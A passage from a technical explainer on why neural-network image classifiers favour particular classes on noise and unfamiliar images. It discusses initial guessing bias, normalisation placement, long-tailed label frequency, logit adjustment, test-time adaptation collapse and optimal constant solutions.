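Francazi and colleagues also found the bias in several larger designs, including ResNets, whose shortcut connections let the signal skip layers, and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to each other. They also tested MLP-mixers, which process patches with simpler fully connected layers. The tests covered two-class and many-class problems, and the bias worsened as the number of classes grew. The experiments directly counted argmax predictions, the classes that the networks scored highest.

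Real photographs tended to produce a stronger bias than random numbers, as expected from the link with correlation. Photographs already resemble each other, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and many pictures share a bright sky or a dark border. The difference depends on the dataset. *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, a later work by the same group, found that the shares on CIFAR-10 closely followed the predictions for random inputs, while those on MNIST departed from them more. MNIST's pictures of handwritten digits are mostly empty background, so they have many pixels in common.

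The bias also appears when only the end of a network is untrained. A common way to build a classifier is to take a network trained on a large dataset and replace its last layer with a new "head" for the classes of interest. Francazi and colleagues did this with EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, and two classes from CIFAR-10. The predictions were biased before the head was trained, and more strongly with a deeper head than with a single-layer one. This could matter when the new task has few labelled examples, because training is then short and may not remove the bias.

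Francazi and colleagues also describe raising the softmax temperature, which means dividing all logits by a constant greater than one, as a way to reduce the bias. This narrows the gap in probability between the classes but doesn't change the share of inputs assigned to each class.

### Normalisation before or after the activation function

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which re-centre and rescale the activations. Batch normalisation does this separately for each unit, using its values over a batch of images. Layer normalisation does it separately for each image, using the values of all units in the layer. Designers can place either kind before or after the activation function, and usually choose by trial and error.

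*Where You Place the Norm Matters* shows that this choice has a large effect on the initial bias of a ReLU network.

| Type | Placed before ReLU | Placed after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Mild bias that does not grow with depth | Nearly even answers |
| Layer normalisation | Bias that grows with depth | Nearly even answers |

Normalisation after ReLU removes the positive mean that ReLU creates, so the condition for the bias no longer holds. If normalisation comes before ReLU, ReLU makes the mean positive again.

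Batch and layer normalisation differ when placed before ReLU because ReLU networks develop units with different centres. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's own average over the images, which removes these differences. Each layer then behaves like the first, so γ should stay near its single-layer value of 0.47 at any depth. Layer normalisation subtracts the average over all units, which is already close to zero before ReLU in a wide untrained network because the positive and negative centres cancel. The individual units therefore keep their centres, and the bias grows from layer to layer as it would without normalisation.

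The plots in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* support this for both random inputs and CIFAR-10. With normalisation after ReLU, the shares form a narrow peak at 50% in both shallow and deep networks. With batch normalisation before ReLU, they cover the whole range from 0% to 100% at both depths. With layer normalisation before ReLU, they move towards 0% and 100% as the network gets deeper.

The same paper then compares two versions of a ResNet-9 trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, one with batch normalisation before ReLU, as is standard, and one with it after. The second version started with a lower γ and learned faster, and its largest predicted-class share fell earlier. Training accuracy eventually became similar, but a gap in test accuracy remained, which the paper interprets as a sign that the initial bias can have lasting effects on generalisation. This interpretation is uncertain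 because moving the normalisation layers also changes how the network computes its answers throughout training and afterwards, so the lasting gap might come from the design itself rather than the biased start.

### How training absorbs the bias

A network can't become accurate on balanced data while it assigns most images to one class, because any images it assigns beyond that class's true share are misclassified. Training therefore has to remove the bias, at least on images like those in the training set.

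The cross-entropy loss shows how this happens. For each image, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of a class is the class's softmax probability, minus one if the class is the correct answer. Averaging over the training images gives the slope for the class's bias term:

slope = (average probability of the class) − (proportion of images with that label)

If an untrained network gives "cat" an average probability of 0.8 when only half of the images show cats, the slope of the loss with respect to the "cat" bias term is 0.3, so gradient descent lowers that term. It also changes the other weights, mostly in response to pictures of dogs, because pictures of cats already have a low loss. Bassi and colleagues found an extreme case in a ReLU network with large initial weights, where the gradients for the most favoured class were numerically zero on a batch of CIFAR-10 images.

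The stronger the initial bias, the longer it takes to correct. Francazi and colleagues trained an MLP-mixer on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 and varied γ by shifting the pixel values, without changing the architecture. With stronger initial bias, the largest class's share of predictions took longer to fall, and accuracy rose only as that share fell. They saw the same pattern with ResNets and vision transformers. Very strong bias made training much slower.

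Francazi and colleagues suggested on this basis that networks with an even start learn fastest. Bassi and colleagues, who include all three researchers from that earlier paper, concluded instead that the most trainable starting point is a biased one, but that its bias disappears quickly. They connected γ with an older theory of which random networks can be trained. In that theory, the gradients shrink towards zero from layer to layer if the initial weights are too small and explode if the weights are too large. At the boundary between the two, called the edge of chaos, the gradients remain stable through many layers. Bassi and colleagues prove that very deep networks at this boundary are strongly biased, because the signals of all images converge there.

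Experiments by Bassi and colleagues support this. A tanh network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images reduced to two classes, learned fastest from its most biased starting point. Networks that started with even predictions performed poorly. They also fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With its original weights, the transformer had a weak initial bias and trained well. Multiplying the weights by 0.5 made the bias strong and multiplying them by 1.5 reduced it, but both changes made training worse.

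These findings conflict less than they appear to, because each study changed something that can make training easier or harder for reasons other than the bias. Bassi and colleagues changed the size of the weights, which affects the gradients as well as the bias. Their tanh networks that favoured no class before training had exploding gradients, which may be why they learned poorly. Francazi and colleagues changed the offset of the input, and *Where You Place the Norm Matters* changed the position of the normalisation layers.

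The comparison least affected by this problem comes from *Where You Place the Norm Matters*. It generated many copies of one small ReLU network and grouped them by the share of inputs they assigned to each class before training, so the design and data were the same in every group. The biased and balanced copies learned at different speeds. In the biased copies, accuracy early in training was much higher on the favoured class than on the other, as if the dataset had been imbalanced.

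Such a gap can mislead a researcher who compares settings after short training runs, because the best-scoring model may still mostly predict the class it predicted most often before training. This is probably the clearest practical consequence of initial guessing bias. It applies to models that have not finished training and are tested on images from the same source as their training data.

### Does the initial favourite return on unfamiliar images?

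Training corrects the average probability that the network assigns to each class only on the training images. The network's initial bias towards a class could therefore persist on unfamiliar inputs even after training has removed it elsewhere.

A linear classifier, which computes its logits directly from the pixels, can keep some of its initial bias after training. Each training step changes the weights of a class by a weighted sum of the training images. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST pictures are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Training therefore never changes the weights for these pixels from their random initial values, unless the procedure also shrinks all weights, as many do. These weights have no effect on a handwritten digit because they are multiplied by zero. But noise with values between 0 and 1 fills these pixels too, so the untrained weights add roughly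 the same amount to the logit of a class for every noise image. That amount is the average brightness times the sum of those weights, and the same kind of product determines the centres of the classes before training.

Whether this effect decides which class is over-predicted depends on what the trained weights contribute. In a collection of colour photographs, hardly any pixel is always zero, and in a deep network the later layers receive activations that training has changed. The example shows that the initial preference can survive training, but not that it does in the networks people use.

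*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines the broader question of whether a trained network still depends measurably on its starting weights. It cites theoretical work on linear networks, where the starting weights influence which of several possible solutions training reaches. This kind of dependence need not involve the initially favoured class, since two networks could start out favouring the same class and still classify noise differently after training.

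Francazi and colleagues, *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, and Bassi and colleagues all measure the winning class directly before training and, in part, during it. None of them follows the initially favoured class through to predictions on OOD inputs after training, so their results don't show whether a network that first classified everything as a cat will later classify noise as a cat.

Even if the initial preference did survive training, the theory could predict only which designs will favour some class, because the random draw of the weights decides which class that is. If the initial favourite determined how a network classified noise, retraining the same design from new weights should usually change the result, but Dai's noise images went to the same class after retraining. A purely random choice also fits poorly with the four networks of Menn and colleagues, three of which mostly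 output "cat". If each network's class had been drawn at random from ten, at least three would have agreed in fewer than 4% of cases.

Network design might still strengthen a trained model's preference for a class, without affecting which class it favours, by making the signals of different noise images more alike. Bassi and colleagues report that signals behave much the same way in pretrained networks as in untrained ones. If so, ReLU, max pooling and depth could help narrow the range of classes the model predicts, while the training data determines which class it favours.

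A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could train 50 copies of a ten-class network from different random weights and record the class each copy predicts most often on noise before and after training. If the class favoured before training had no influence on the one favoured afterwards, the two would match in about five copies by chance. Ten or more matches would occur by chance in only about 2% of such experiments. The researcher would have to scale the noise the same way both times, because shifting the pixel values can change which class an untrained network predicts most often.

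## Label frequency in the training data

Network design can make a classifier favour one class, but which class depends on the randomly drawn weights. The label counts of the training data, however, indicate the likely class in advance. If 90% of the training pictures show cats, "cat" is the best guess for a picture that the network can't recognise. Many real photo collections are long-tailed, meaning that a few common "head" classes hold most of the images and many rare "tail" classes have only a few each.

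Label frequency can't be the only cause of over-prediction. The CIFAR-10 networks of Dai and of Menn and colleagues were trained on equal numbers of images per class and still assigned most noise images to one class. This leaves open how much frequency adds when the classes are unequal, and on which inputs.

### The head start of a common class

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that of all the pictures to which it gives a 70% chance of "cat", 70% do show cats. The probabilities of an ideally calibrated classifier follow Bayes' rule, which Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, take as their starting point:

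P(class | image) = P(image | class) × P(class) ÷ P(image)

P(class) is the prior, the probability of the class before anyone has looked at the image. Its usual estimate is the class marginal, the proportion of each label in the training data. Taking logarithms and subtracting one class from another gives the difference between two logits:

lead of cat over dog = ln [P(image | cat) ÷ P(image | dog)] + ln [P(cat) ÷ P(dog)]

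The left-hand term measures the evidence in the picture. The right-hand term is the same for every picture and favours the more common class. If 90% of the training images are cats and 10% are dogs, it favours "cat" by ln 9, or 2.2 logits. If the ratio is 100 to 1, it favours the common class by 4.6 logits. With the 90/10 split, the classifier predicts "dog" only if the picture is more than nine times as likely among dogs as among cats.

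For a picture that doesn't favour either class, this classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90%. But it predicts "cat" for every such picture, so the predicted-class share is 100%.

Label frequency affects the prediction more when the evidence from the picture is weaker. Suppose the evidence term is normally distributed across pictures, with the same spread for cats and dogs, and averages equal in size but opposite in sign. We can then calculate how often a calibrated classifier predicts the common class on a test set that is half cats and half dogs.

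| Accuracy if both classes were equally common in training | Share of the common class after 90/10 training | Share after 100-to-1 training |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 53% | 60% |
| 84% | 76% | 95% |
| 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With clear pictures the common class gains only a few points, even at 100 to 1. With poor ones it takes nearly everything.

However, the calculation assumes that the network was trained on pictures as poor as the test pictures, and so learned how much weight to give weak evidence. Training on clear photographs does not teach a network to do this in fog. It may score some class ten logits above the others in fog, and a 2.2-logit advantage from label frequency would then hardly matter. The advantage is even smaller on ImageNet, where each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, so frequency can account for at most ln(1,300 ÷ 732), or about 0.6 logits. That seems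 too little to explain why a network labelled a quarter of the foggy photographs "geyser".

### Longer weights for common classes

In a real network, the head start for frequent classes can build up in the bias terms, the weights of the last layer, or both. The size of the part in the weights depends on the input.

For a single image, a step of gradient descent changes the weights of a class by the image's features, multiplied by the learning rate and by one minus the class's probability, or by minus the probability if the image belongs to another class. Suppose that there are K classes, all with probability 1/K at first, and that class c makes up a proportion π of the training images. Suppose also that the average features of each class consist of a part m that all classes share and a part d that is particular to the class. Averaged over the training set, the first step is then

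change in weights of c = learning rate × [(π of c − 1/K) × m + (π of c) × (d of c) − (1/K) × sum over all classes of π × d]

CIFAR-10-LT, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, has 12,406 training images, of which 5,000 (40.3%) are in the most common class, airplane, and 50 (0.4%) are in the rarest, truck. In the first step, the weights for "airplane" therefore move by 0.303 m along the part shared by all images, while the weights for "truck" move by −0.096 m. Each class's weights also move along the part particular to that class, and this step is 100 times as large for "airplane" if the two classes' parts have equal length. Later steps narrow the gap as the probabilities adjust, but "airplane" begins with longer weights and a positive response to the shared part. An unfamiliar image that contains some of the shared part therefore also raises the logit of "airplane".

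One class's weights can grow longer than another's only when there are three or more classes, because with two classes the steps for the two sets of weights are equal and opposite.

One correction, τ-normalisation, divides the weights of each class by a power of their length. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined it with a training method for detecting unfamiliar images. Accuracy rose from 73.30% to 73.33% on ten classes, and from 39.3% to 40.9% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100-LT. If unequal lengths accounted for much of the bias in those networks, one would expect a larger gain.

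The features show the opposite effect. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) found that feature vectors for images of rare classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those for images of common classes in the networks it plotted. This would fit with shorter weights for rare classes, since longer features can make up the difference, but feature length is only indirect evidence about weight length.

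### Subtracting the head start

If the head start is known, we can remove it. Menon and colleagues proposed a correction called logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training proportion from its logit:

adjusted logit of class c = logit of class c − ln (proportion of c in the training data)

To correct for label frequency, divide each predicted probability by the class's proportion of the training data, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a network trained on 90% cats and 10% dogs gives a picture a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The divided values are 0.78 and 3, so "dog" wins with an adjusted probability of 79%. The picture contained evidence for a dog, but not enough to outweigh the higher frequency of cats in training. If the classifier is calibrated, choosing the class with the highest adjusted probability gives the lowest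 possible average of the per-class error rates. The correction can also be made during training, by adding the log of each class's proportion to its logit and leaving that term out afterwards.

The correction is exact only if the logits contain exactly this head start, and on OOD inputs nothing ensures that they do. Take a ratio of 100 to 1 and a set of noise images:

- If the network's output on every image equals the class marginal, the common class leads by 4.6 logits. Subtracting 4.6 leaves a tie, and small differences between images then decide the prediction.
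- If the network gives both classes equal logits, the adjustment puts the rare class ahead by 4.6. The model now labels all the noise with the rare class, so the correction has itself created a preferred class.
- If the common class leads by 8 logits because its weights are long or the noise resembles its pictures, it still leads by 3.4 afterwards.

How well logit adjustment works on OOD images therefore depends on whether it correctly assumes how the network responds to them. No published test seems to count the predicted classes of OOD images before and after adjustment, but some tests measure how well the adjusted networks detect such images. Wang and colleagues combined logit adjustment with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated pictures to the training set and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. The adjustment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 73.3% to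 73.9%, but the AUROC for detecting OOD images fell slightly, from 89.9% to 89.5%. This isn't surprising, because outlier exposure trains the network to produce equal logits on unfamiliar images, and subtracting the head start from equal logits overcorrects.

Miao, Pang and colleagues got a better result in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023) by putting the unrelated pictures in an extra class. With this outlier class in place, adding logit adjustment raised the AUROC from 89.9% to 91.6% and accuracy from 74.5% to 76.7%. The network can assign an unfamiliar picture to the outlier class, so the offsets between the ordinary classes matter less.

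Peng and colleagues trained a network with log-prior adjustment and without unrelated pictures. Using the highest softmax probability to detect such pictures, their network reached an AUROC of 81.3% on CIFAR-10-LT, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary network of Wang and colleagues. But Peng's network was also far more accurate on known classes, at 84.1% compared with 72.3%, so the two networks must have differed in more than the adjustment.

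### Should unfamiliar images follow the label proportions?

*Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a classifier shown an out-of-distribution (OOD) image should give each class its prior probability, which is its frequency in the training data. Many detection methods assume instead that every class should get equal probability. The proof assumes that the content of OOD images is statistically independent of the known classes. Seeing such an image then gives no information about the class, so the probability of each class given the image is its prior.

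It is less certain that this theorem applies to a real network. Training makes softmax outputs approximate the probability of a class given an image like those in the training data, but it doesn't make them match the probability given an OOD image. If the output were the class marginal for every OOD image, the network would always predict the most common class. In Lee and Lee's experiments, however, the predictions for 1,000 foreign objects were spread over several classes.

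Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that the outputs lean towards the class marginal (the label frequencies in the training data). Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet101 on a long-tailed selection from ImageNet and tested it on four collections of unfamiliar images. They multiplied detection scores by a factor that shrinks as the softmax output gets closer to the class marginal. If outputs on unfamiliar images resemble the marginal more than ordinary outputs do, this should make those images easier to flag. With the ODIN score, AUROC rose from 60.7% to 77.7% on average, and from 60.1% to 90.2% on a collection of plants and animals. When they instead subtracted the class marginal from the softmax probabilities and took the highest result, AUROC rose only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

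These are detection scores, so they don't measure how many OOD images the classifier assigned to common classes. But the large gain with ODIN would be hard to explain if the classifier had no tendency to favour those classes, since the factor penalises only similarity to the label proportions.

### Where unfamiliar images go after long-tailed training

Liu and colleagues come closest to directly counting which classes are over-predicted. They trained networks on CIFAR-10-LT with three detection methods and recorded the predicted class of each out-of-distribution (OOD) image that the detector had wrongly accepted as familiar. With all three methods, the networks tended to assign these images to head classes, which have the most training examples. The familiar images that the detectors wrongly rejected as OOD came mostly from tail classes, which have the fewest.

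The head start can explain both results. Suppose the training data has 100 airplanes for every truck. If a truck picture is 100 times as likely among trucks as among airplanes, the head start of "airplane" cancels this evidence, and the two classes get equal probability. An airplane picture with equally strong evidence gets odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of "airplane", a probability of 99.99%. A detector that uses confidence will therefore reject the truck and accept the airplane. An unfamiliar picture may look only slightly more like a truck, with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1. The network then labels it "airplane" with 91% confidence, and the detector probably accepts it.

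The count by Liu and colleagues includes only the OOD images that the detector wrongly accepted, so it is good evidence about confident mistakes but may overstate the preference for head classes among all OOD images. Suppose that a network assigns 500 of 1,000 OOD images to head classes and 500 to tail classes, with no preference. If the detector accepts 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, because predictions of head classes are more confident, it accepts 200 and 50 images. Head classes then make up 80% of the accepted images.

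Miao and colleagues report that networks trained on long-tailed data often put OOD images into head classes with high confidence. Their plot for CIFAR-100-LT shows the average probability that a network assigned to the known classes on six OOD collections, not the number of predictions for each class. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, repeat the claim and credit it to Miao and colleagues. *MARVEL* (2026) also describes networks as overconfident on head classes. The claim is now common in this literature, but not all the papers that make it counted predictions.

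Feng and colleagues also sort unrelated training pictures into three equal groups, called head-like, neutral and tail-like, by how much probability a network gives to the head classes and to the tail classes. This assumes that a picture's content affects the network's prediction alongside class frequency. The groups are equal by design, so they don't show that a third of unfamiliar pictures go to tail classes.

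Wang and colleagues mapped the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT and found that OOD images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horse and ship, while the common classes were well separated from them. This overlap implies only that the network gives the OOD and rare-class images the same label. That label could just as well be a common class, with the horses misclassified along with the OOD images, so the finding doesn't show that the network over-predicts rare classes.

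Such errors on rare classes are frequent enough to have their own measure, the false head rate, which *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) defines as the share of tail-class (rare) images that a model predicts as head (common) classes. Measuring this rate in the overlapping region of the feature map would show whether the model assigned the OOD images there to rare or common classes.

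In *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) ran a trained classifier on all the images in a large unrelated collection and counted how often each class was its top prediction. They used each class's share to decide how strongly to penalise confident answers in a further round of training. They report that the shares were uneven in several tasks, including for networks trained on the balanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The distribution they illustrate is for a different task, labelling the pixels of street scenes.

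Their settings are weak evidence about the role of label frequency. They raised each class's share to a power before using it, where 1 keeps the differences between classes and 0 removes them. They used a power of 0.75 for both long-tailed datasets, 0.25 for balanced CIFAR-10 and 0.025 for balanced CIFAR-100. At 0.025, a class with ten times the share of another counts only 1.06 times as much. If they chose these powers for the best detection, the differences in share were more useful after long-tailed training, but not necessarily larger. Measuring their size would require the counts themselves.

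### Changing the labels and keeping the rest

A correlation between class frequency and predictions can mislead, especially on CIFAR-10-LT. As Wang and colleagues note, its class sizes decrease in alphabetical order, so airplane is always the most common class and truck the rarest. If a classifier labels an OOD picture with a lot of blue sky "airplane", the frequency of that class and the picture's resemblance to airplane photos explain the prediction equally well. Experiments that change only the class frequencies are more informative.

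Wang and colleagues found that the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by the highest softmax probability was 85.9% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% for one trained on CIFAR-10-LT. Some of that drop could be due to the size of the training set, because CIFAR-10-LT has only a quarter as many images. Jiang and colleagues compared long-tailed and balanced selections from ImageNet with the same total number of images, and detection was still clearly worse after long-tailed training. They also repeated the experiment ten times with randomly chosen tail classes and report stable results for their method. Unequal label frequencies therefore affect how a network responds to unfamiliar images. Because both studies measured detection, it is still unclear how much of the effect is a shift towards common classes.

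An intervention by Zada, Benou and Irani comes closer to the question. Their method, called OPeN, is meant to improve accuracy on rare classes. A common remedy for imbalance is to show the network the few images of a rare class more often, which risks memorising them. OPeN replaces some of the repeated images with pure noise but keeps the rare class's label. The probability of replacing an image of class c is

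(1 − images of c ÷ images of the largest class) × 1/3

On CIFAR-10-LT, none of the training images labelled "airplane" are noise, while 33% of those labelled "truck" are. If the resampling evens out the classes, about a quarter of all training images in this phase are noise, and each of the two rarest classes has about 13% of that noise.

Lee and Lee repeated this experiment and looked at the predictions for their 1,000 foreign images from CIFAR-100. They compared three networks: one trained ordinarily, one trained with resampling of the rare classes in the last phase, and one trained with OPeN in the same phase. The OPeN network assigned fewer of the foreign images to common classes and more to rare ones. It was also less likely to mistake images of rare classes for common ones. Compared with resampling alone, its accuracy was 8.2% higher on the two rarest classes and 0.9% lower on the two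 most common.

The network trained with noise and the one trained with resampling started from the same training schedule and had balanced classes in the last phase, so the noise seems to have had an effect beyond that of equal label counts. Plausibly, it trained the network directly on what to predict when an image contains nothing recognisable. The features of out-of-distribution (OOD) images had not moved noticeably closer to those of the rare classes, so the change was probably in how the network mapped features to predictions.

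However, OPeN also changes the normalisation layers so that they process the noise separately from the photographs, and the shift in predictions could partly come from this change. OPeN's accuracy was 85.0% with these layers but 81.8% with ordinary batch normalisation, which is below the 83.2% for resampling without noise. Research groups have also drawn different long-tailed subsets of CIFAR-10, and Lee and Lee found that this alone changed the accuracy of ordinary training from 78.4% to 81.2%.

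Class frequency does not explain the predictions on pure noise. All of Lee and Lee's noise images were assigned to classes 2, 4 and 6. The numbering starts at 0 with the most common class, so these are bird, deer and frog, with 1,796, 645 and 232 training images. Lee and Lee report this while comparing the three networks and don't specify whether it applies to all of them. In two of the three, frequency would favour other classes. In the network with ordinary training, it gives "airplane" an advantage of 1.0 logits over "bird", 2.0 over "deer" and 3.1 over "frog". In the network trained with OPeN, the noise labels favour "truck" and "ship". In the third, which used resampling without noise, frequency would give no class an advantage. Something else must have favoured these classes, and "bird" was also the top prediction on noise in Dai's networks, where all classes were equally common.

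A cleaner test would be to train one classifier on CIFAR-10-LT and another with the order of the class sizes reversed. If the predicted label for unfamiliar objects changes from "airplane" to "truck", label frequency determines it. If both classifiers label static "bird", frequency has little effect on that prediction.

### When the training labels disagree

The head start for common labels depends on the classifier being calibrated and always predicting the more probable class. Many networks are trained until they reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. These interpolating networks behave differently on ambiguous images.

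In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, relabelled a random 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a WideResNet to zero training error. Nothing in a cat picture shows whether it was relabelled, so the best strategy on new images is to call every cat an animal. The network instead called roughly 30% of the test cats objects. Other animals were largely unaffected, even though the network had never seen the label "cat".

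The network's answers thus reproduced the label proportions in the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal compare the network to a sampler, which draws a label at random according to its probability instead of choosing the most probable one. They find the same behaviour in decision trees and kernel methods, and prove a version of it for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each new image the label of the most similar training image. About 30% of test cats have a nearest neighbour with the wrong label, so the classifier mislabels them. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that neural networks depend on nearby training images in some similar way.

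A slight imbalance in the training labels should affect an interpolating network much less than the argmax rule alone would suggest. If cats and dogs are so blurred that nobody can tell them apart, and 90% of the training labels are "cat", a calibrated classifier that picks the most probable class labels all such test pictures "cat". An interpolating network should label about 90% of them "cat". On a test set with equal numbers of both, the calibrated classifier therefore over-predicts "cat" by 50 percentage points and the interpolating network by about 40. With a 60/40 training split, the excess is still 50 points for the calibrated classifier but only about 10 for the interpolating network.

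These results concern new images from the same source as the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal say that a related property, the rate at which two separately trained networks agree, deteriorates on inputs from other sources. The nearest-neighbour picture also suggests that the classifier should treat noise differently from blurred cats. Blurred cats are scattered among many training images with different labels, so the labels it gives them vary. A thousand noise images with nearly identical features would all have the same few neighbours, so they would get the same label regardless of the overall label proportions in the training data.

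### Classes that are only names

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures, without a fixed list of labels. A user turns them into classifiers by supplying the class names as text, and the model predicts the name whose text features best match the picture. The training data has no class marginal, but some names occur in captions far more often than others, so one might expect the model to prefer the common ones.

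The usual training method works against this. For each picture in a batch, the model has to give the correct caption a higher score than the captions of the other pictures. A common caption appears often as the correct answer, but it also appears equally often among the wrong ones. With large batches, the score that minimises this loss is

score of a text for an image = ln [P(text | image) ÷ P(text)] + a constant for the image

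This kind of model already divides out the frequency of the text, as logit adjustment does. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a perfectly trained version would therefore give common names no advantage.

Real models are imperfectly trained, and a class name that occurs in few captions gives them little to learn its appearance from. Pictures of that class may then match a more common name better. This would look like a frequency preference, but the cause would be poor knowledge of the rare class, and subtracting a constant wouldn't fix it. *Panda* reports a shift in CLIP's average class probabilities on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which could involve a frequency preference, poor knowledge of rare classes, both or neither. Finding out would require counting how often each class name occurs in the captions and comparing the counts with the predicted-class shares on a probe set. OpenAI has not released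 CLIP's training captions, so the comparison needs a similar model trained on public data.

### When the model supplies its own labels

In all these cases the labels come from people or captions. In test-time adaptation, a trained model instead keeps learning from its own predictions on new, unlabelled pictures, to adapt to a new camera or to fog. If the model over-predicts a class, that class becomes common in what it learns from, which can strengthen the model's preference for it.

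A frequent approach is to adjust the network so that the entropy of its softmax probabilities falls on each new image, which makes its predictions more confident. For two classes, let ℓ be the lead of cat over dog and p the probability of "cat". A step of gradient descent on the entropy changes the lead in proportion to

ℓ × p × (1 − p)

Each lead moves further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. If the model could adjust its output for each image separately, it would only become more certain of its existing answers. But the images share the same weights and constants, so the majority can shift the other images' leads in the same direction as their own.

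Suppose that the model favours "cat" by 1 logit on 60% of the images and "dog" by 1 logit on the other 40%, and that training can change only a constant added to the lead of "cat" over "dog" on every image. The average push on the constant is positive because the cat images outnumber the dog images. As the constant rises, the leads on the dog images shrink towards zero, where ℓ × p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so their push in the opposite direction weakens. Once the constant exceeds 1, the model predicts "cat" for every image, and the constant keeps growing because this lowers the entropy further towards zero. The share of images classified as "cat" has risen from 60% to 100% without the use of any labels.

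If the leads are 3 logits instead of 1, the constant settles at about 0.36 and no predictions change. The confident cat images contribute little because p × (1 − p) is small for them, and the dog images counteract the shift more strongly as their lead shrinks. Collapse is therefore a danger mainly when the model is unsure, which is also when people would most want to adapt it.

Training on the predicted labels themselves can have a similar result. Training raises the constant until the average probability of "cat" matches its share of the predictions, which moves some uncertain images from "dog" to "cat". The model labels these images "cat" in the next round, so the share it has to match rises. If the leads follow a normal distribution with a positive mean, this continues until almost no "dog" predictions remain.

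*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, in which Nielen and colleagues report their class counts, is about this problem. The predictions for their foggy photographs and tissue slides show how unequal the classes can already be when adaptation begins.

A common safeguard is to add a term to the loss that rewards an even spread of predictions across the whole batch. In the example with leads of 1 logit, a strong enough term would hold the constant down. But this relies on the new pictures being balanced. If a pathologist's next hundred slides are all healthy, the term will push the model to predict tumours in some of them.

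## Weak input signals: the output falls back on the network's constants

Label counts alone do not explain which classes Lee and Lee's networks predicted for noise. Another possible explanation is the part of a network's output that doesn't depend on the image. Most layers add bias terms or other constants to the signal from the image. The signal from an ordinary photograph outweighs these constants, but if a distorted image leaves only a weak signal, the constants could determine the logits, and every such image would get nearly the same output.

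Kang and colleagues give the fullest account of this mechanism. They claim that the constants together produce an output close to the best one a network could give without seeing the picture.

### The optimal constant solution

Suppose that a network has to give the same output for every image. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the output that makes the average training loss as low as possible under this restriction:

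OCS = the constant output f that minimises (1/N) × sum over the N training images of loss(f, label)

Its value depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the average loss of a constant output is

average loss = − sum over classes of (proportion of c in the labels) × ln (constant probability of c)

The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of c is the constant probability of c minus the proportion of c. All the slopes are zero only if every probability equals the corresponding proportion, so the OCS is the class marginal. With 90% cats and 10% dogs, a constant answer of 90% "cat" has an average loss of 0.33. An even split has a loss of 0.69, and an answer of 99% "cat" has a loss of 0.47 because the loss on each dog is very large. Many sets of logits give the same solution, since adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

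With squared error, the average loss is the mean of (f − target)². Its slope is 2 × (f − average target), which is zero when f equals the average target, so the OCS is the average target. If the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this average is again the class marginal. If the targets are rewards, the OCS is the average reward.

Kang and colleagues also used a loss for predicting a quantity such as a person's age, where the network outputs a mean and a spread. For this loss, the OCS is the mean and spread of the ages in the training data.

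### Outputs on unfamiliar data

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, five times each, and tested them on data that differed from the training set in a particular way:

- CIFAR-10, tested with artificial corruptions
- 200 classes of ImageNet, tested on sketches and artistic renditions
- product pictures of furniture, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings
- two collections of ImageNet categories, one of living things and one of objects, tested on subtypes that the training set left out
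- skin lesions, tested on patients from other countries
- faces labelled with ages, tested with blur
- Amazon reviews, tested on other reviewers

For the models with probabilistic outputs, the researchers measured each prediction's distance from the OCS with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and averaged it over the test set. For models trained with squared error, they used the squared distance. The distance to the OCS fell as the OOD score of the test data rose, fairly consistently across the losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

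If all K classes are equally common, the divergence has a simple form:

distance to the OCS = ln K − entropy of the softmax output

On balanced data with ten classes, the distance to the OCS, measured in natural logarithms, is 2.3 if the network puts all its probability on one class and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. A falling distance therefore means falling confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had already observed. The results with other losses add evidence that the outputs move towards a particular value rather than simply getting smaller. In the models that predict a mean and a spread, the predicted spread grew as the images became less familiar, but it should have fallen if unfamiliar images merely shrank every output.

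The evidence on images is limited to convolutional networks, because the only transformer tested was DistilBERT, a language model. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident anyway, which would bring them closer to the OCS even without a general tendency to revert. Kang and colleagues also caution that the distance to the OCS is comparable only between test sets with roughly the same mix of labels.

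### How the signal shrinks

If we collect a layer's weights in a matrix, a ReLU layer with bias terms computes

output of layer = ReLU(weights × activations + bias terms)

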